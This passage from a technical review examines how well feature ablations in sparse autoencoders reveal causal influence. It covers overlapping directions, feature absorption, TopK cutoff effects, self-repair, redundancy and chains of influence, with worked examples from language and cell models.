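In a layer with 4,608 features, measuring co-activation on 200 cells takes 200 clean runs, while ablating every feature on every cell takes up to 921,600 more. A researcher who can't do that many runs has to choose which source features to ablate, and Guo and colleagues consider scores from observed activations useful for finding candidates.

Some association scores are better than others at finding features with large effects. Guo and colleagues used several methods to select up to ten features per task, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. Sets selected by gradient had larger effects than sets selected by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in every combination of model and task. In most combinations, they also had larger effects than sets selected by the difference in mean activation between two classes, which is the numerator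 of contrast d. But a more elaborate association score, which allows for dependence between features, did better than the gradient on average in one of the four models.

A source that is inactive on the whole sample needs no ablated runs. A shortlist based on co-activation should include pairs with a strongly negative PMI, because the source may be suppressing the target. In a language model, the researcher should count co-activation over whole inputs as well as at single positions, to include influence that passes between positions through attention.

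Shortlisting sources saves more computing time than shortlisting targets, because one ablated run gives the response of every later feature. A shorter list of targets still reduces the number of statistical tests. To find out what the shortlist misses, the researcher can ablate a random sample of the excluded sources and count how many have effects as large as those of the shortlisted sources.

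## Whether the intervention changes one feature and no other

An ablation measures a source feature's influence only if the edit changes the source feature and affects the target only through that change. In the rusty keys example, the experimenter subtracted 6.0 times the plural-noun direction and attributed the raw effect of −1.5 to the plural-noun feature. She assumed that the subtraction removed only information about the plural from the activation.

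Philosophers of science have worked out what this assumption requires. Woodward (2007) defends an interventionist theory, in which a causal claim describes what would happen to the effect if the cause were ideally manipulated. An ideal manipulation changes the effect only through the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains why free human action is an inadequate basis for such a theory. The conditions therefore concern what the manipulation changes, regardless of who carries it out.

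Philosophers call a manipulation fat-handed if it changes several variables at once. A pill that contains a painkiller and a sedative is a fat-handed test of the painkiller, because patients may feel better thanks to the sedative. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* applies the idea to the relation between a mechanism and its parts, because changing the whole also changes some of the parts. Ablating a feature raises a similar problem, since the feature's direction covers many entries of the activation and other features use the same entries.

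### Directions that overlap

In a simple example, an activation has two entries and two features, with directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap. If each feature contributes 5 times its direction, the activation is $5v_1 + 5v_2 = (8, 4)$. The encoder in this example measures each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction.

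| | Activation | Reading along $v_1$ | Reading along $v_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the edit | (8, 4) | 8 | 8 |
| After subtracting $5v_1$ | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 |

The edit left the second feature's contribution at $5v_2$, but that feature's reading fell from 8 to 5. The drop equals the size of the edit times the overlap, $5 \times 0.6 = 3$.

A better encoder avoids this in two dimensions. With the row $(0, 1.25)$, which is orthogonal to $v_1$, the second feature's reading is 5 both before and after the edit. But SAEs have many more features than the activation has entries, so an encoder row generally can't be orthogonal to every other feature's direction. The same problem arises in the network's later layers. They receive the activation, not the SAE's list of features, so anything that responds to $v_2$ generally also responds when the experimenter subtracts $v_1$.

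Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove a limit on how much these overlaps can distort a network's output. They compare a network that uses readings like those in the table with an ideal one that receives each feature's true contribution. When someone raises one feature by $\delta$, the average squared difference between the two outputs is at most a baseline term, which exists even without an intervention, plus

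$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A \rVert^2\,\delta^2\,(d-1)\,\mu$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\mu$ is the average squared dot product between two different features' directions, and $\lVert A \rVert$ is the strongest response of the output to any combination of features. Larger edits and larger overlaps therefore allow more distortion. The theorem gives only an upper limit and leaves out TopK, so it doesn't estimate the distortion in a real model.

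When there are more features than entries, the overlaps can't all be zero. Miller and colleagues use an SAE with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries. By the Welch bound, the root-mean-square dot product between two of its features must be at least 0.02. Ablating a source with an activation of 5 would then typically change another reading by about 0.1. This raw effect is small, but $d_z$ doesn't depend on the slope when responses are linear. A target that is active on every input could therefore pass a threshold on $|d_z|$ because of an overlap this small.

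To see whether reducing the overlap makes interventions cleaner, they trained four SAEs for the middle of Gemma-2-2B, three of them with a penalty on overlapping directions. They then fine-tuned the model around each SAE on maths problems. In each SAE they found 12 features for male first names, and on 30 problems they switched off one name's feature and added another's, making 3,960 swaps in total. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strictest penalty and in 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems was about the same. When they replaced the "Mike" feature with one for aquariums, the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer.

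Those percentages measure how often the intended change occurred. To measure unintended changes, Miller and colleagues checked how much of the original answer's wording survived the swap. On average, 77.3% of its tokens remained in the same order with the strictest penalty, compared with 76.3% with no penalty. With the two weaker penalties, the average was lower than with no penalty.

These experiments also don't measure interference in an ordinary model, because the researchers retrained the model to work with each SAE. An SAE trained to have less overlap might help less with an unmodified model, since the later layers would still respond to the same directions.

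### Splitting and absorption

Even an edit that changes only one SAE feature can mislead if that feature doesn't match its label. One cause of a mismatch is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE uses several features for something that a smaller SAE represents with one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". An experimenter who ablated only one would underestimate the influence of "starts with L".

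Absorption is harder to notice because the feature has exceptions that its label doesn't mention. In layer 3 of the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that is active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" is active there instead, and its direction contains some of the "starts with S" direction. The "short" feature is about a fifth as aligned with that direction as the main feature is, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

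They confirmed this by ablation. On the token "short", ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before ablating the feature.

Absorption happens because SAE training rewards using few active features. The word "short" always starts with S, so representing the word and its first letter separately takes two active features. The SAE can reconstruct the activation just as well with one if the "short" feature's direction includes both and the "starts with S" feature stays off. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial example with four orthogonal features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into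 the more specific one. They also report absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Suppose a later feature promotes "S" as the answer to a question about a word's first letter. When the word is "short", the "starts with S" feature is already at zero, so ablating it doesn't change the later feature. Ablating the "short" feature lowers the later feature's activation. A graph for this input would therefore have an arrow from "short" and none from "starts with S", although the later feature depends on the first letter. Ablating the "short" feature is fat-handed with respect to the two concepts, because it removes the word's identity and its first letter together.

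Effects on a later SAE might in principle reveal absorption. The "short" and "starts with S" features are never active on the same token, but removing either should lower later features that depend on the first letter. An informal project on Gemma-2-2B searched for pairs with this pattern, but the method didn't work well. Features for "Barack" and "Obama" would also fit the pattern, because no token is both words and the two have similar effects. Other pairs were never active together in about a million prompts, until someone wrote a prompt that activated both.

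The method can't work if the later SAE has absorbed the same feature. Ablating "short" then affects only the later "short" feature, and ablating "starts with S" affects only the later "starts with S" feature. A feature graph would have two unconnected arrows and nothing to indicate that both sources carry information about the first letter.

### Matching directions without matching activity

A researcher who has a direction for a concept, for example from a probe, may ablate the SAE feature with the most similar direction. Bal's audit of an artificial network shows how often this picks a feature that does nothing. The network compresses 32 true features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal used SAEs with 128 features each and presented each of the 22 true features alone 500 times.

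Bal found that 17 of the 22 best matches in the poor SAE (77%) were never active, compared with two in the good SAE. The 77% is a share of all 22 matches, although Bal describes it as a share of the features that passed a standard test of similarity, a cosine of at least 0.90. Bal names only one of the 17 inactive matches as having passed. When Bal retrained the SAEs with a fully reproducible procedure, 18 matches in the poor SAE passed the test, and three of those (17%) were never active. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and two (9%) were never active. For features that pass the test, these percentages are therefore better estimates than 77%.

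All five inactive matches in the retrained SAEs had the same cause. The network had stored some pairs of true features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned a single feature for each pair. Bal's comparison ignored the sign of the cosine, so both members of a pair matched that feature almost perfectly. But SAE activations can't be negative, so the feature was active for only one member. Also requiring the signs to agree would have excluded all five matches.

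Ablation and steering gave different results in the same five cases. Ablating the shared feature had no effect on the second member of the pair, but adding a negative multiple of the shared feature's direction raised that member's output strongly and specifically. An ablation effect of zero therefore doesn't mean that the direction has no influence on the network.

Bal's evidence comes from one small network, and the retrained results use a single training run for each SAE. A first test on GPT-2 Small found too few close matches to give a useful rate. Only seven of 83 concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those matches was never active. The test also showed that matching by direction can be unreliable, because one SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

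### Ablating a matched feature in another SAE

If a feature is a unit of the network and not just a product of one SAE's training, a second SAE should contain a feature whose ablation has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and paired each feature with one in every other SAE, using the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity in direction.

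For each pair, Li ablated the two features separately and recorded the changes in the network's final output on the same images. If $\delta$ is the change from the first ablation and $\delta'$ the change from the second, the pair passes when

$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

The difference between the two changes can therefore be at most half the size of the first change. A second ablation with the same effect at half the strength would barely pass.

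| Setting | Active features per position | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

Chance can't explain these passes, since there were none when Li shuffled the pairs or matched features to SAEs whose directions had stayed random. But even in the best setting, three in ten ablations didn't carry over to the matched feature.

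Feature splitting explains few of the failures. If the second SAE had divided a feature into parts, removing the right combination of them should have had the same effect as removing the original feature. Li fitted a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE to each original feature, and the number of passes rose only to 345, 1,104 and 1,852.

Two features can also have nearly the same direction and be active on different parts of an image. Li therefore proposes a cheaper check, which compares what the two features add to the activation at the layer where the edit takes place. The error, on the same scale as before, is

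$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across positions, and $r$ is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. With $c = 0.95$ and $r = 1$, the error is about 0.20 if $\rho$ is 0.95, but 0.58 if $\rho$ is 0.75. This check needs no ablated runs, and with the same limit of 0.25 it predicted the wrong outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li added it after seeing the main results, but it did about as well on new images.

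Li measured effects on the network's output, and only in vision models, so the pass rates may not apply to feature graphs of language or cell models. An arrow in a feature graph also depends on two SAEs, one for the source feature and one for the target, so it could be less stable than either feature alone.

### Targets near the TopK cutoff

The target's SAE can make a small change in the activation look large. In the rusty keys example, TopK could turn a drop of 1.5 in the linking-verb feature's score into a drop of 4.0 in its activation. This happens often. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair trained on neighbouring layers of a small Pythia language model. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next SAE kept in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left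 the top $k$ accounted for 73–84% of the total squared change in activations. In a pair of SAEs without TopK, the features that switched on or off accounted for only 5%.

Attribution graphs that keep the original set of active features miss these changes. Li proposes a margin graph, which adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then reapplies TopK. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121 times the size of the actual change.

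The margin graph predicted the SAE's activations better than the standard graph did, but it was worse at predicting the model's behaviour. Li put each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M, keeping the SAE's error term at its clean value, and measured the change in the model's preference for the right verb form. The average error in predicting the change caused by the real ablation was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237.

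This happens because the features that enter or leave the top $k$ exaggerate the change in the model. Their changes, decoded back into an activation, were typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change. In the real ablated run, the SAE's error term also changes, which cancels the excess. So part of the response to ablation in a feature graph comes from the SAE dividing nearly the same activation differently between its features and its error term.

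The cutoff also makes graphs from different seeds look less alike than they are. Li wrote each feature of one SAE as a combination of a few features of another, and used these combinations to reconstruct the first SAE's attribution graph from the second's. This recovered 85% of the graph between the first SAE's active features (measured by squared size) when Li used all of the second SAE's features, but only 47% when Li used just the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff made up 73% of the difference. The two SAEs were therefore fairly similar in how they described the layers' responses, and differed more in which features were active enough to appear in the graph.

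Pairing features one to one, as researchers often do to compare SAEs, recovered much less. On the whole graph, including inactive features, one-to-one pairs recovered 22% and combinations recovered 57%. An arrow that seems to be missing from a second SAE's graph may therefore appear in that graph as several weaker arrows between other features.

### An edit has an effect whatever the feature is called

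A defender of feature graphs could reply that the measured effects are real even if the vector is mislabeled. The experimenter subtracted a known vector from the activation, and the target changed when the later layers processed the result. Whether an edit is fat-handed also depends on which variables we choose. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting $5v_1$ changes the readings along both $v_1$ and $v_2$, but only one of the activation's two entries.

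The reply works for claims that mention only the edit and the measurement. For example, it remains true that subtracting a certain direction in layer 0 of Geneformer lowers a certain SAE feature in layer 6 on K562 cells. The reply also works for claims about control. If adding a direction reliably changes a model's answers in a useful way, an engineer can use it without knowing exactly what it represents.

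Claims about concepts need more evidence than this. For example, Kendiukhov's feature 3717 has two labels, only one of which concerns DNA damage. Its measured effect is the same under either label, so the measurement can't show whether the arrow is about DNA damage. Finding no effect also doesn't show that an influence is absent. Ablating the "starts with S" feature on "short" has no effect, even though the model uses the word's first letter. The number of arrows from a feature may also change with the SAE's seed or its value of $k$, so a hub in one graph may not be a hub in another.

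To test a claim about a concept, an experimenter can change the concept in the input and check whether the later features respond as they did to the ablation. In the rusty keys example, she could replace "keys" with "key" and "were" with "was", and compare the result with that of ablating the plural-noun feature. She can also repeat the ablation with SAEs trained from other seeds. If an arrow reappears between matched features, it is less likely to be an accident of one SAE, although all the SAEs may have absorbed the concept in the same way.

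## Redundant causes, compensation and chains of influence

An ablation can leave a target unchanged even though the source feature influences it, because another feature may be enough to keep the target active. *Representation in large language models* (2025) therefore treats a change after ablation as evidence that the ablated part plays a role, but doesn't treat the absence of a change as evidence that it plays none.

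### When either cause is enough

Mueller explains the problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, although the two throws together clearly broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each is sufficient on its own.

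A target feature behaves like the bottle if it saturates. Suppose sources A and B each contribute 1, and the target can't exceed 1:

$$T = \min(1,\; A + B)$$

Ablating feature A alone leaves the target feature at 1, and so does ablating feature B alone. Ablating both lowers it to 0. An experimenter who ablates one feature at a time measures an effect of zero for each, and so records no influence of either on the target.

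In preemption, a backup acts only when the first cause is absent. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the first cause and miss the backup. That is true only if the backup is partial, because if it takes over completely, ablating the first cause doesn't change the output. A feature graph can help reveal the backup because it records intermediate features. If ablating feature A switches on feature B, the graph contains an arrow from A to B with a positive raw effect, which is a reason to ablate both.

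Redundancy can also make a graph unstable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that when a model has several pathways for the same function, it may not need any single connection. A search that removes connections one by one has to keep some of them, and small differences between datasets can decide which. Two different circuits may then perform the same computation.

When Mueller wrote in 2024, researchers had found preemption in large language models but no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination. He expected causes in a network to usually add up, so that each has some measurable effect of its own.

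### Self-repair in language models

The known cases of preemption come from research on self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for the loss of an earlier one. Researchers first noticed it when they ablated the main attention heads in GPT-2 Small and backup heads took over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues then found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that ablating one attention layer of a language model could cause another to compensate. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy, can't be the only explanation for self-repair, because their models were trained without it.

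Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct next word's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair has been observed in several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

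Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from normalisation. Before producing its output, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model scales up everything that remains. If the correct word has a logit of 10 and the scaling increases by 2%, the logit gains about 0.2 even though no other component changed its output.

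More recent work questions whether the other components switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. They moved these core neurons in steps from their normal value to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the model's preference. Within this range, they describe the contribution of direction $r$ as a straight line:

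$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the clean run, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights because they oppose the core neurons even in the clean run.

Suppose the core adds 10 to the preference for "True" and a counterweight subtracts 3 in response, for a total of 7. Removing the core's signal also removes the counterweight's response, so the preference falls by 7 instead of 10. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, the self-repair is 3, although no backup has switched on. A true backup would stay inactive until the core's signal had mostly gone, so its contribution wouldn't change linearly with that signal.

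The lines fitted at three steps predicted the two steps between them with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. It may matter less here because deleting a neuron's value usually shortens the residual stream, whereas replacing it with another natural value need not. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at a single answer position, and chose the directions for their connection with words such as "true" and "false". They also tested GPT-2 Small's original task, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the same pattern, all as counterweights. These results are enough to doubt the standard account of backups, but not to show that all self-repair works this way.

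*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model with random changes of the same size and found that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things and searched the rest of the network again for a backup. It found no strong compact replacement in any of four models, but the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

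The raw effect measured for a feature graph is a total effect, so it is still correct when self-repair occurs. However, a small total effect doesn't prove that the source's direct effect was small.

### Pairs and triplets in Geneformer

Ablating features together can reveal redundancy that single ablations miss. Kendiukhov tried this in Geneformer with eight triplets of features, seven from a single biological pathway each and one that combined DNA damage with cell division. He ablated every combination within each triplet on 200 leukaemia cells and measured the response in layer 17. He then divided the joint effect by the sum of the single effects:

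$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

The ratio was about 0.59 for triplets from one pathway, compared with 0.74 for pairs. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects in 4,703 of 5,000 responses and larger in only seven. He concluded that Geneformer is highly redundant and has no "higher-order logical gates" that require several features at once.

He attributes the figure for pairs to his study of the four graphs, but according to its own text, that study covers only single-feature ablations. The figure itself isn't in doubt, because the pairs within the eight triplets also had average ratios of 0.72 to 0.78.

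The conclusion has two separate problems. The first is that values of $d$ don't add, even when the effects do. Suppose three features each lower a target by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across cells, so each has a $d_z$ of −1. If their effects add and vary independently, ablating two of them lowers the target by 2 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and ablating all three lowers it by 3 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}$. The ratios are then

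$$\frac{2/\sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 0.71, \qquad \frac{3/\sqrt{3}}{3} \approx 0.58$$

Perfectly additive effects can therefore produce almost exactly the ratios that Kendiukhov reports. This assumes that his $d$ is $d_z$, as it probably is, and that the features have similar values of $d$. If he divided by the spread of the target's activations instead, additive effects would give a ratio near 1. The mean changes in raw units would show whether the effects are additive, but he doesn't report them.

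The same arithmetic explains why he found so few ratios above 1. With three equal, independent sources and the same spread, the joint drop would have to be more than 73% larger than the sum of the single drops for the ratio to pass 1. The mixed triplet's ratio of 0.56 also fits this explanation. If features from one pathway were redundant because they carry the same information, a triplet from different pathways should have a higher ratio.

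Using raw effects would not solve the second problem. In the table, A and B are both 1 before a removal and both 0 before an addition. The ratio is the effect of removing both divided by the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

| How the target depends on A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Ratio | Add A | Add B | Add both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effects add: $0.5A + 0.5B$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
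| Either is enough: $\min(1, A + B)$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | undefined | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Both are necessary: $\max(0, A + B - 1)$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Chain: B copies A, the target copies B | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

If a target needs both features, removing either one removes the whole effect, and removing the second changes nothing. This kind of logical gate, which Kendiukhov rules out, would therefore give a ratio below 1, which is what he found. Features that back each other up would give a ratio above 1, because the target falls only when both are removed. His result therefore can't exclude gates that need both features, and it doesn't support redundancy in the sense of Suzy and Billy.

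A chain also gives a ratio below 1, and chains are likely in this experiment because each triplet's features came from layers 0, 5 and 11. If the layer-0 feature acts partly through the layer-5 feature, the two ablations remove some of the same influence. The features may then be "redundant" in a weaker sense, since the same information appears at several points along one route. In his study of the four graphs, Kendiukhov had argued that features mostly carry necessary information "rather than redundant information", because most ablations lowered their targets.

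### Influence along a chain

A can influence B, and B can influence C, without A influencing C. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

The boulder threatens to kill the hiker but also makes him duck, and these two effects on his survival cancel. In an earlier example, feature A likewise added 4 to feature C directly and subtracted 4 through feature B, so removing A left C unchanged.

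A chain can also break because the first effect is too small to trigger the second. Suppose ablating A lowers B from 10 to 8, and C is active whenever B is above 5. Ablating B switches C off, so the graph has arrows from A to B and from B to C, but ablating A has no effect on C because B stays above 5.

Because effects are averaged over inputs, A may also influence B in many cells where B has no influence on C. Kendiukhov draws an arrow only when the response is consistent in more than 70% of cells, so two arrows that barely pass might have only about 40% of the cells in common.

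Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which a chain does hold. One set requires two values of A, $a_1$ and $a_2$, that lead to different outcomes:

1. Setting A to $a_1$ makes B take the value $b_1$.
2. B having the value $b_1$ is enough to make C take the value $c_1$.
3. Setting A to $a_2$ makes B take the value $b_2$.
4. $a_2$ and $b_2$ together make C take a value $c_2$ that differs from $c_1$.

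The hiker example fails the last condition because the hiker, who ducks only if there is a boulder, lives either way. A second set of conditions is sufficient but not necessary. It requires that every value of B be obtainable by setting A, and that every path from A to C go through B. Changing A can then produce any change in B that would alter C.

Mueller doubts that either set often holds for individual features. Many other features usually influence B, and there are many routes around B. All influence passes through the whole residual stream at one layer, but that is too complex to interpret as a single cause. He therefore recommends treating each arrow as a local relationship and drawing no conclusion about features that aren't directly connected by an arrow.

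Kendiukhov describes a sequence in scGPT that runs from protein quality control in layer 0 to stress detection in layer 2, DNA repair in layer 4 and biosynthesis in layer 6. He draws arrows from layer 0 to layers 2 and 4, and from layer 4 to layer 6. There could be no arrow from layer 2 to layer 4, because he ablated features only in layers 0, 4 and 8. His list of circuits also has no arrow from the layer-0 feature to the layer-6 feature, but he recorded how every later layer responded to the layer-0 ablations, so he could check for that effect without running the network again.

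### Do graded effects avoid these problems?

The bottle either breaks or doesn't, but a feature's activation can change by any amount. One could therefore object that a redundant source would still have a small effect, and that a partial influence would still reach part of the way along a chain.

Mueller replies that the problems remain in a different form. A can strongly influence B, and B can strongly influence an output, while A has almost no effect on that output because it also activates something that cancels B's contribution. Several overlapping causes may each have a measurable effect that greatly understates their combined effect. If the saturating target could reach 1.2 instead of 1, removing either source would lower it by 0.2 and removing both would lower it by 1.2.

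He adds that researchers usually turn graded effects back into yes-or-no answers by applying a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 on the raw effect would discard both sources in this example. A threshold on $d_z$ might keep them, because a drop of 0.2 on every input has a very large $d_z$. This insensitivity to raw effect size makes $d_z$ misleading elsewhere but would help here. It would not help with a fully saturated target, because each source's individual effect is then exactly zero.

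Mueller also argues against accepting some missed causes to keep the search manageable, because models may represent some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a graph would systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

### Searching for redundant causes

Ablating sets of features is the direct remedy, but the number of sets grows quickly with set size. The 4,065 active features in layer 5 of Geneformer form about 8.3 million pairs and 11 billion triplets. Kendiukhov needed 17.7 hours to ablate the features one at a time, so at the same rate the pairs alone would take about four years.

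A greedy search needs fewer ablations than testing every combination of features. The experimenter ablates the feature with the largest effect, keeps it off, tests all the others again, and repeats. This works well for preemption, since removing the first cause exposes the backup. It can fail for simultaneous overdetermination, where ablating any single feature has no effect and the search therefore can't identify which feature to remove first.

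For small groups, researchers can test every combination. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) did this with groups of 12 neurons, each with 4,096 subsets. Small language models answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). Yavuz then patched in the neurons' values from a question about the main character alone (Simba). Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Some smaller subsets, including single neurons, had the same effect. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons each changed the answer.

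Changing either subset was enough to lose the right answer, so ordinary interventions would detect both, unlike in the redundancy of Suzy and Billy. Such alternatives were also more common when the model had only a weak preference for the right answer, which a small change could overturn. Joint effects were typically about 80% of the sum of the single effects. But Yavuz chose the neurons by their individual effects, measured or estimated, so the groups probably excluded neurons that fully back each other up.

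Sets of features need the same controls as single features. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero lowered a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal and showed no sign of carrying information about the particular city.

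Adding and removing features one at a time takes far fewer runs than testing every set. In the table, when either A or B is enough to activate the target, adding one alone activates it, although removing one alone does nothing. Removal detects sources that are both necessary, which adding one at a time would miss. Mueller therefore recommends both. This roughly doubles the number of runs, and the experimenter has to choose inputs on which both sources are absent, since adding A to a saturated target changes nothing. A positive result from adding a source also doesn't show that the source usually has that effect.

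More varied inputs can separate the effects of source features that happen to be active together. Mueller imagines one feature for geographical terms and another for political terms, both of which activate a feature for country names. On questions that contain both kinds of term, each source feature may seem unimportant when ablated alone. A question about only rivers or only elections would activate just one of them, and ablating it would show its effect.

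A more varied dataset also helps with redundancy inside the SAE. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes features that add nearly the same direction to the activation but are active on different inputs. A graph based on a narrow dataset might include one and omit the other. However, each source feature is active on a smaller share of a more varied dataset, so the experimenter needs more inputs in total.
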